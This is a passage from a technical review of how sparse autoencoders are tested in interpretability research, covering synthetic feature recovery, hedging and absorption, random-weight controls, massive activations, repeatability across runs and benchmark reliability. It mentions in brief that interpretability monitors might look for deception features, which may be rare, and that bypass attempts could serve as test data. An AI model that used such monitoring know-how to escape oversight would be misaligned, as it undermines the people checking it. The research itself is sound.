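Small reconstruction errors are the least serious of these problems. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and shows that a small enough error in the data causes only a small error in the dictionary.

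### Three thousand known features

Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They gave every SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 (average number of active latents) of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

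The test had two versions. In one, every feature was active in 1 out of 160 inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real SAEs.

| Design | Equal frequencies: variance explained | Equal frequencies: features recovered | Unequal frequencies: variance explained | Unequal frequencies: features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
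| BatchTopK | about 67% | 3 of 3,200 | about 71% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | about 67% | almost none | about 71% | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none | about 71% | 7–9% |
| TopK | – | 99.9% | about 71% | 43% |

With unequal frequencies, TopK found about five times as many features as the other designs, but its explained variance was the same.

A rough calculation shows that even random directions can reconstruct data well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with it. Subtracting the best multiple of that direction removes $0.34^2$, or 12%, of the squared length. Repeating this for 20 steps, with the best direction for the remainder each time, would leave $0.88^{20}$, or 8%. An SAE with random directions would do worse, because a one-step encoder can't choose directions one after another like this, but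 67% is well below the 92% that this procedure would remove.

When frequencies differ, common features also account for most of the explained variance. The features are independent, so each contributes variance roughly in proportion to how often it is active. In this experiment, the most common 7% of features account for half the variance and the rarer half account for less than 1%, so an SAE could ignore 1,600 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. This matters for safety work because the features people most want to find, such as those for deception, may be rare.

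TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other designs failed because of how they were built and trained. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this. They also call TopK's advantage an artifact of the synthetic setup, because on real activations TopK scored little better than versions of itself with random parts. This is weak evidence, since their main argument is that the scores they used on real activations don't show whether an SAE has found true features.

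Recovery can fail even when reconstruction is much better than 71%. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained SAEs with the standard penalty on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight features active on average. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, with errors of less than 0.2% of the variance. But none of 200 training runs recovered the whole dictionary, and in the best setting only 3.6% of features had a matching latent, by a stricter standard (a cosine of 0.95). Doubling the length of training in one setting made almost no difference.

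However, these SAEs were hardly sparse. They used between 75 and 123 latents per activation on average, more than the number of dimensions, so good reconstruction was easy. Counting the active latents would have revealed a problem. The strongest sparsity penalty in the study was also weak (0.01, for features with strengths between 1 and 2), and a stronger one might have given different results.

### Two features that occur together

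Real features are often correlated, which can lead training to combine them. Suppose feature $a$ marks text written in French and feature $b$ marks text about France, and the two are orthogonal unit vectors. When at least one is present, both are present 80% of the time, and each occurs alone 10% of the time.

One SAE has latents $a$ and $b$, and another has latents $a$ and the merged direction $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. If only one latent can be active at a time, their squared errors are as follows.

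| Features present | Share of cases | Error with $a$ and $b$ | Error with $a$ and the merged direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| $a$ alone | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ alone | 10% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Average | | 0.8 | 0.05 |

The incorrect SAE has one-sixteenth of the correct SAE's error. If two latents may be active, the correct SAE's error falls to zero while the incorrect SAE's stays at 0.05, so the correct SAE reconstructs better under this limit. A penalty on the size of the latents can still give the incorrect SAE a lower loss. When both features are present, the correct latents add up to 2, while the merged latent is 1.41. Averaged over all cases, the loss is about $1.8\lambda$ for the correct SAE and $1.3\lambda + 0.05$ for the incorrect one, so the incorrect SAE has the lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.1.

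Researchers call this kind of mixing "feature hedging." It occurs when an SAE has too few latents, or is allowed to use too few at once, to represent correlated features separately.

A related failure, feature absorption, occurs when one feature never appears without another. Let $a$ now stand for "animal" and $b$ for "dog". Every dog is an animal, so $b$ never occurs alone and the merged dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly. It also uses one latent for a dog instead of two, so any positive penalty favours it. The latent with direction $a$ then responds to cats and horses but not to dogs. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a model with two latents, that both the standard penalty and TopK favour absorption over the correct solution when both reconstruct equally well.

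*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numerical quantities that stops responding to dates and percentages once the SAE has separate latents for those. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate this latent would see numbers every time and could easily miss that it no longer responds to dates and percentages. Adding latents should reduce hedging, but it may make absorption worse by creating more specialised latents.

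### The wrong number of active latents

Researchers choose L0 without knowing how many features are really active. They often treat it as a trade-off in which a lower L0 gives simpler but somewhat less accurate descriptions. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that the choice of L0 can also change which features the SAE learns.

One experiment used five features at right angles in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five exactly. Another SAE started at the correct solution but was trained with L0 set to 1.8, and its latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. When the correlations were negative instead, these components were negative too. The researchers give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative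 component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

In a larger test with 50 features in 100 dimensions, 11 features were active on average. The SAE learned every feature when its L0 was 11. At an L0 of 18, many latents were correct but others mixed several features, and at an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture. The group then built an SAE by hand with all the correct features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the wrong features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one.

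Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction against L0. On such a plot, a method that always found the correct features would look worse than existing methods wherever L0 was too low.

These 50 features were all at right angles to each other and fewer than the dimensions, so the data contained no superposition, the problem that SAEs are supposed to solve. Even so, a wrong L0 was enough to spoil the result. The right L0 is not always enough to prevent failure, since three of the four designs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment had the true value and still failed.

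Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features. If each latent stands for one feature, its direction should be nearly at right angles to most inputs, because most inputs lack that feature. A latent that mixes many features will overlap with more inputs. They measure this overlap for latents that should be inactive, and in the toy data it was smallest at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, latents also detected known concepts best at the L0 this method indicates. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0.

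This is useful evidence, but the method may be less reliable when true features overlap, as they must in superposition, because even correct latents would then overlap with many inputs. There may also be no single right L0. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on more complicated synthetic data in which the L0 that gave the best directions differed from the one that gave the most accurate pattern of activity.

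### Correct directions, wrong values

Even a perfect dictionary can come with wrong latents. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in two dimensions:

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z = (0.5,\; 1.0,\; 0.8)$$

Each column of $D$ is a feature's direction. One feature has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along the other dimension. The activation is $Dz = (0.5,\, 0.2)$. An SAE that has learned $D$ exactly and uses the same weights in its encoder infers the latents $(0.5,\, 0.2,\, 0)$. The strongest feature now has a smaller latent than the feature with strength 0.5, and the remaining feature has a latent of zero.

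The reconstruction is still exact. If $e$ is the error in the latents, the error in the reconstruction is $\|De\|^2$. Here $e = (0,\, 0.8,\, 0.8)$, and the two errors cancel because $0.8-0.8=0$. So $e$ lies in the null space of the readout, as did the invented features of the neural models in earlier sections.

Cui and colleagues prove that this kind of solution minimises the reconstruction error when features that share dimensions are arranged as opposite pairs or regular polygons. They also prove that the solution recovers the true latents as features become extremely sparse. When only one feature is active at a time, it has no other feature to cancel with. Their theory omits the sparsity penalty and the constant offsets that many SAEs have, and it assumes that the encoder and readout share their weights.

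The example is also a little unfair to SAEs, because the latents $(0.5,\, 1.0,\, 0.8)$ and $(0.5,\, 0.2,\, 0)$ produce the same activation, so no method could distinguish them from the activation alone. Later layers that receive only this activation couldn't either. One might therefore say that 0.2 correctly describes the information available to the network at that point, even if it doesn't correctly describe the text.

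As a remedy, Cui and colleagues weight the reconstruction error so that dimensions shared by many features count for less. They use each dimension's variance as a rough guide to how few features share it. In simulations with relatively dense features, this brought the latents closer to the true features without much effect on reconstruction. On the language model Pythia-160M, it added 3.8 percentage points to the average score for how well a short description predicts a latent's activity. That score measures how interpretable the latents are, so it does not show that they became more faithful. Reweighting also can't help in the example above, because the reconstruction error there is already zero.

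*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* argues that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary together do not guarantee correct latent values. It derives an upper bound on the error that depends on how much the dictionary directions overlap and how many are active, and a lower bound that reflects instability between the encoder and the readout. Adding a penalty for latents that are not self-consistent made the latent values more accurate on synthetic data.

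### Failures that better training would not fix

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* studies the training objective itself, averaged over unlimited data, which removes bad luck in training and too little data as possible explanations for these failures. Even then, in its simplified model, the objective can favour merging features and splitting one feature into several. Absorption arises when the model selects directions one after another, because each choice changes what is left to reconstruct. The order of selection can also cause different random seeds to produce different dictionaries.

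The same paper shows that recovering a feature's direction does not guarantee recovering its pattern of activity, or vice versa. In the dog example, the latent for "animal" has exactly the right direction but does not activate for dogs. The merged latent activates for every dog and nothing else, but its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction. A researcher could use the merged latent to detect dogs reliably, but using its direction to remove "dog" from an activation would also remove "animal".

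Training may not produce a failure even when the objective favours it. A research agenda by Lionel Levine contains a proof that, when there are two features and one never occurs without the other, the best sparse dictionary merges them. Plascencia followed an experimental protocol from the same agenda. In some settings every feature belonged to such a pair, but no latent in the 200 runs met the definition of a merger. A further 3,300 runs with a faster training method also produced none. These results do not contradict the proof, which assumes ideal sparse codes and only two features, but they do mean that theorems about the best possible dictionary are an uncertain guide to the dictionaries that SAEs learn.

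### From synthetic data to real networks

Korznikov and colleagues argue that their data were easier than real activations, because the features were independent and the SAEs had the correct settings. They conclude that an SAE that fails on these data should do no better on a language model. This is reasonable with respect to correlations between features, which make merging and absorption more likely.

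In another respect, their data may have been harder. According to a standard result that Hillar and Sommer cite, recovering $k$ active features out of $m$, even with a known dictionary, takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(m/k)$. For 20 features out of 3,200, $k\log(m/k)$ is 101, about the same as the 100 dimensions available. If Gemma-2-2B had as many features as Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had latents, 73,728, with 160 active, it would be 981, well below the 2,304 available. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a language model may have more dimensions relative to $k\log(m/k)$ than this simulation did.

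Recovery ranged from almost nothing to 99.9% on the same data, depending on the design. Shi and colleagues warn that recovery percentages from different studies can't be combined into a common rate, because each study uses its own data and its own definition of a match. The synthetic experiments therefore show that an SAE can reconstruct well yet recover features poorly, but we can't use them to estimate what fraction of a language model's features an SAE has found.

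More realistic data give a less one-sided picture. SynthSAEBench, a benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations, hierarchies and very unequal frequencies. Korznikov and colleagues tested the same four designs on it. With 100 latents active, the results were:

| Design | Variance explained | Average cosine between each feature and its nearest latent |
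|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The group also ran each design with 20 active latents. Across all eight runs, ranking the SAEs by explained variance gives almost the same order as ranking them by recovery, with only BatchTopK and JumpReLU swapping places in the table above. Explained variance therefore helped identify which SAEs recovered more in these runs, but it was a poor guide to how much they recovered. An SAE that explained 89% of the variance had an average cosine of only about 0.5.

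Board games allow a test on a real trained network. A transformer trained to predict chess moves from written game records also learns to represent the board, and researchers know where every piece is. In one such test, reported by Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) measured how well single SAE latents identified properties of the board, such as a knight on a particular square. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on an untrained network. Linear classifiers trained to detect each property from the trained network's activations scored 0.98. The SAEs had therefore found real structure, but their individual latents missed much of what the network represented.

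In the same study, SAEs with 8,192 latents recovered more of the board than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes were indistinguishable on scores that did not use the board. However, the board is a human list of what the network ought to represent, and an SAE could score badly because the network represents the game differently. For example, the network might have one feature for a threatened king, while the list has a separate entry for every square.

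## How can a sparse autoencoder be tested when the true features are unknown?

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers test its SAEs indirectly. For example, they compare a trained SAE with a partly random one, train an SAE twice and compare the results, or put its output back into the network to see whether the predictions change. Each test can expose certain failures, but none can confirm that the latents are the network's true features.

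### Autoencoders with random parts

If a score measures whether an SAE has found meaningful features, an SAE that cannot learn them should score badly. Korznikov and colleagues built three such controls, all of which start from random weights:

- **Frozen decoder.** The readout directions keep their random starting values. Training can still adjust the encoder, which decides when each latent activates.
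- **Soft-frozen decoder.** Each readout direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's directions stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the readout.

They trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The table gives average results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 latents active. Probing measures how accurately the best single latent detects a concept, such as a profession or a language. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language Parisians speak.

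| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

They also scored interpretability. One language model described each latent from texts that activate it, and a second used the description to predict which other texts would activate it. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen version about 0.87.

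Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match trained SAEs. This is somewhat too strong, because they compare the trained SAE with the best control for each score, and no single control matched it on every score. Trained SAEs also explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, and were significantly better at probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20.

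The controls are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8 times the old direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular one, so a soft-frozen latent can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the decoder is frozen, the encoder can still learn freely. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when latents activate, which the encoder determines, so random decoder directions need not lower them.

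The frozen encoder is therefore the most informative control for those two scores. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, but its probing accuracy of 0.64 is well above chance. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by luck. A trained SAE's probing accuracy of 0.72 should be compared with this 0.64 rather than with the chance level of 0.5.

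The causal editing score also has a baseline that is easy to miss. It averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the random controls scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test detected almost no useful edits by either.

Korznikov and colleagues see these results as evidence against the scores, not against SAEs, and describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods. If an SAE would score 0.72 with either the true features or random directions, a score of 0.72 is no evidence either way. A new design that clearly beat the controls would have better evidence in its favour. They also found that after 5% of its training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance while most of its readout directions were still close to their random starting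 values. By the end of training, it explained 86%. This suggests that an SAE can achieve most of its reconstruction accuracy before it has found many new directions.

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that SAEs produce features even for untrained transformers. An untrained transformer's activations still depend on the words it receives, so an SAE can develop a latent that responds to one word, and a short description will predict well when that latent activates. The control is most useful when a score measures something that only a trained network would compute. In the chess test, for example, SAEs scored much lower on an untrained network, probably because the position of a piece depends on many earlier moves.

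### One direction with most of the variance

Explained variance can also be high because the data are easy to reconstruct. Language models often produce "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few positions in a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained share $U$ splits into two parts:

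$$U = w\,U_{\text{dominant}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U/(1-w)$. For the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, $1/(1-w)$ is about 890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of its total variance but did not explain 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. An SAE that reconstructed only the dominant direction would have explained about 99.9% of the total variance.

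Gemma-2-2B is much less affected, but one direction still accounts for 78% of the variance at its middle layer, close to the 79% that the soft-frozen SAE explained at a neighbouring layer. The two groups may have treated extreme activations differently, so this is only a hint, but it would help explain how nearly random directions could account for so much of the variance.

The dominant direction also makes SAE training less repeatable. Suppose the direction is $(1, 0)$. One latent with that direction can reproduce it, but so can two latents with directions $(0.5,\,0.87)$ and $(0.5,\,-0.87)$, because their second coordinates cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the parts that cancel can point almost anywhere, so each training run can find a different combination. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so it doesn't penalise using two latents instead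 of one if there are enough active latents to spare.

Delisle and Tan found that such latents made up only about 1% of each SAE but often appeared to be the most important. They ranked latents by how much the network's predictions worsened when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random seed. In the example, removing the latent $(0.5,\,-0.87)$ leaves the other latent's 0.87 uncancelled, which gives the activation a component in a direction where it had none. Delisle and Tan tested this explanation by removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside the dominant direction. In four models, this worsened predictions 88% to 100% as much as removing the whole latent. A latent can therefore have a large causal effect without representing anything the network computes.

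To correct this, they subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back before passing the reconstruction to the network. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell by 34% for Qwen-2.5-7B but by less than 5% for the other models.

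A small penalty on the size of the latents had a similar effect on repeatability. In the example, the two latents add up to 2 and the single latent equals 1, so the penalty favours the single latent. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of matched top-50 latents from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active latents and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The usual plot of reconstruction against sparsity would not have shown this difference in repeatability.

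More repeatable latents were only somewhat more useful for changing a model's output. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by changing five latents. When they left latents aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking, the success rate rose from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 9% in GPT-2 and 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

Computing explained variance with and without the first principal component (the direction of greatest variance) shows whether a good score comes from that one direction, so the problem is easy to avoid. In several public collections of SAEs, the unexplained share of variance was only 2% to 5% larger outside that direction than overall. For the Qwen Scope collection it was about 99 times as large, but removing the most extreme 0.8% of activations, as the makers of that collection did in training, reduced the difference to about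 3%.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

If the data and the training method determine the features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on Llama-3-8B in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and found that only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. Delisle and Tan found higher rates, between 44% and 68%, even after their correction. But they counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with any latent in the other run was at least 0.7, so several latents could match the same one.

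A low match rate between runs rules out a single SAE giving the complete and unique list of a model's features, but it doesn't show that the unmatched latents are false. Suppose a model has 100,000 true features and each SAE run finds a random 30,000 of them. Only about 30% of the latents from one run would appear in the other, even though every latent in both was correct. Two runs might also represent the same plane with different pairs of directions, like the rotated latents in the section on identifiability. Delisle and Tan cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the subspaces spanned by groups of features largely recur even when individual features do not. In that case, the SAE has found real structure, but the individual latents are partly arbitrary.

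A high rate of agreement between training runs does not show that the features are true. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same components every time on the same data, yet few researchers would call them the network's features. If the training objective favours merging "animal" with "dog", every run may learn the same merged latent, just as models of neural recordings can learn the same false latent.

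Repeatability also depends on how much data an SAE trains on, and much more so than reconstruction does. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Even with 5 million tokens, the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well as those of the full-data SAEs. The features matched much less well:

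| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These results are for Gemma-2-2B, and "ReLU" means an SAE with the standard penalty on the size of its latents. A latent has a strict match if its encoder and readout weights both match it to the same partner, each with a cosine above 0.7. Without the cosine requirement, 67% of the BatchTopK latents had a partner after only 5 million tokens, but latents paired this way can have different meanings. In one ReLU pair, the latent from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

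Even these rates may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, both latents have the same index in their respective SAEs, out of more than 16,000. That would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the agreement may come from that shared starting point. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that runs are also probably easier to match when they receive the training data in the same order.

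An SAE that reconstructs better does not necessarily learn more repeatable directions. In one set of GPT-2 results in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), an SAE that selects its directions one after another had the best reconstruction of five designs ($R^2$ of 0.98) but the lowest one-to-one match between runs (0.64). The standard ReLU design had the lowest $R^2$ (0.87) and the highest match (0.86). However, the SAE with the best reconstruction also had 517 duplicate directions, which probably made one-to-one matching harder, and it came second on the paper's other measure of consistency.

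These comparisons mainly concern directions, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that directions can be fairly stable while latent values are not. It therefore calls an SAE identifiable only if independent runs on unlimited data would give approximately the same directions and latent values, apart from order and sign. Someone who monitors a latent for signs of deception needs stable values because the alarm would depend on when the latent activates.

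### Features that survive in larger dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about stability. They assume that a network builds each representation by adding up a few features from a fixed list. They then prove that a good SAE with too few latents will still recover the most common features, provided it uses the right number of active latents. More precisely, it recovers feature $i$ if

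$$p_i \;\geq\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature is active, $m$ is the number of latents, the features are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. The sum is the total frequency of all the features that the SAE has no room for. The guarantee is weak, because it may cover only a small fraction of the latents, but it leads to predictions that researchers can test. Features in small SAEs should reappear in every larger one, and SAEs trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.

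One test compared the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of different sizes and by SAEs trained on different data. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents and were trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the median overlap was 1% and the maximum was 15%, so similar data alone does not explain the overlap between SAEs.

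These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's because the two groups measured different things. Paulo and Belrose measured how many features recur in a second SAE of the same size. Peng and colleagues measured how many features of a small SAE appear in larger ones, which have up to 32 times as many latents. Seventy percent of the small SAE's 4,096 features is about 2,900, or 2% of the latents in the largest SAE. The other 98% could all change from run to run without affecting this result. Both findings are consistent with SAEs reliably finding the common features and choosing among the rare ones partly by chance.

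The results also may not transfer to the SAEs that most interpretability researchers use, which describe activity inside a language model as it processes each token. Peng and colleagues call testing these SAEs a natural next step.

They also offer a more hopeful account of feature absorption, in which a latent for a broad category stops responding to some of its members. They followed a latent for words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, it detected 96% of the words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents, it detected only 24%, because a separate latent responded to those words instead. With 131,072 latents, it detected 95%. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active latents as the largest ones, which suggests that too strict a limit on active latents was the main cause.

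### Putting the reconstruction back

A reconstruction can be close to the original activation and still lack something the network needs. To check for this, researchers replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the network, and measure how its predictions change. This can expose an SAE that reconstructs the large parts of the activation well but misses small parts that affect the predictions.

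The result can look better or worse depending on the scale. A common score is the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_0 - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_0 - L}$$

where $L$ is the network's normal prediction loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is its loss with the reconstruction, and $L_0$ is its loss when the activation is set to zero. Setting an activation to zero can ruin the predictions, so the denominator is often large. If the three losses are 3.0, 3.2 and 10, the SAE recovers 97% of the loss. Yet an increase of 0.2 means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about 18% on average.

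A 2024 experiment with GPT-2 compared SAE errors with random errors. SAE reconstructions of the main stream of activations between layers changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.7. SAE errors therefore seemed to lie in directions that affected the predictions more.

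The comparison may be unfair to SAEs, because random errors are spread evenly over all dimensions, including any that the network ignores. If the network ignored half of the dimensions, half of the squared random error would do no harm, which could account for a factor of about two. But later work suggests that SAE errors are systematic. Delisle and Tan report that Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) could predict much of the error from the original activation with a linear map. Some of the harm is avoidable, since Delisle and Tan's correction for the dominant direction reduced the damage to the network's predictions by up to 44%.

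Like explained variance, the substitution test depends only on the SAE's output, so a perfect reconstruction would pass whatever the latents were. The soft-frozen SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues did about as well on it as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. Substitution is therefore a good test of whether the reconstruction omits something important, but not of whether the latents divide up the reconstruction correctly.

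### Testing the tests

Researchers usually combine several of these scores, and the standard collection is SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits SAEBench in three ways. First, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds to measure the noise. Second, he scored SAEs throughout training to see whether their scores improved and whether the scores distinguished different SAEs. Third, he compared the scores of 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data with how well they had recovered the known features.

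Two of the scores involve removing latents. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents most associated with one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for other categories. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased classifier, such as one trained on data in which every doctor is male, and checks whether removing latents for gender reduces the bias. The table includes versions that remove up to 10 or up to 500 latents. The middle column gives the smallest difference between two single measurements that is unlikely to be noise.

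| Score | Smallest reliable difference | Rank correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.004 | – |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.035 | 0.48 to 0.70 |
| Interpretability | 0.016 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.031 | 0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.086 | −0.64 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.039 | 0.60 |

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs scored lower on SCR. With 10 removed, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP with 10 latents had no correlation with true recovery. With 500, the correlation was 0.71 for features that the SAEs had no room to represent, higher than for features they could represent, so TPP was probably measuring something other than recovery.

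SCR and TPP scores also fell during training when 500 latents were removed. Chanin treats this as a clear sign that the scores are bad, which assumes that training improves an SAE's features. That is usually reasonable, but the training objective can favour merged features, so a falling score could in principle be correct. The synthetic results don't depend on this assumption, so they are better evidence against SCR and TPP.

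Probing did best, particularly the version with 113 datasets, but an SAE can score almost perfectly on it while recovering the true features only moderately well. When the classifier could use 16 latents, almost every SAE in the synthetic test scored above 0.99 at detecting single features it had the capacity to represent, although the average cosine similarity between its latents and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

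The noise also affects comparisons with random baselines. When Korznikov and colleagues probed for five types of concept, the gap between their trained SAE and the frozen-decoder baseline was 0.03, slightly less than the 0.035 needed to tell two single measurements apart. Averaging three runs reduced the noise, but a tie on such a score is weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

The scores did worst at comparing similar SAEs, which is a problem because most new designs differ only slightly from earlier ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. This may help explain why researchers still rely on reconstruction accuracy. It ranks designs more precisely than any alternative, even though the ranking may not reflect what researchers want to know.

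The audit could not check the interpretability and causal editing scores against known features, because both scores require real language. Chanin warns that a score that passes every check on synthetic data may still be wrong for real language models.

### Reading the neurons instead

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that a network's own neurons are easy to understand, which would make a second model unnecessary for explaining them. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to several unrelated things, and this was usually explained by superposition. In the best-known early example, a feature for cars in an image model seemed to be hidden among neurons for dogs. Cammarata, who helped find that example, now believes the field misread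 it, since no later part of the network used that combination.

Cammarata instead proposes that a neuron starts with one job and gains related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think its jobs were unrelated. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons have one main job (counting positive and negative activations separately), 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated method that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons.

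If this is right, using neurons avoids several of the problems above because they are already parts of the network. There is no reconstruction error, no second model that depends on a random seed, and no question of whether the units exist. Other recent work has found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and as faithful as circuits made of SAE latents.

But a real, readable neuron could still be described wrongly. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job. Descriptions also predicted the activity of latents in partly random SAEs well, so accurate prediction alone may not show that a description is right. And many SAEs describe the stream of activations between layers, to which many neurons contribute at once, so understanding each neuron would not by itself explain what a particular direction in that stream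 represents.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) finds Goodfire's work well thought through but asks which texts it used. Interpretability is partly meant to predict harmful behaviour in new situations, so neuron descriptions that work on ordinary text may not be enough. The critic proposes testing them on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. A simple standard would be whether a neuron's description predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Descriptions of SAE latents could be tested the same way.

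## Can a readable latent reconstruct well and still mislead?

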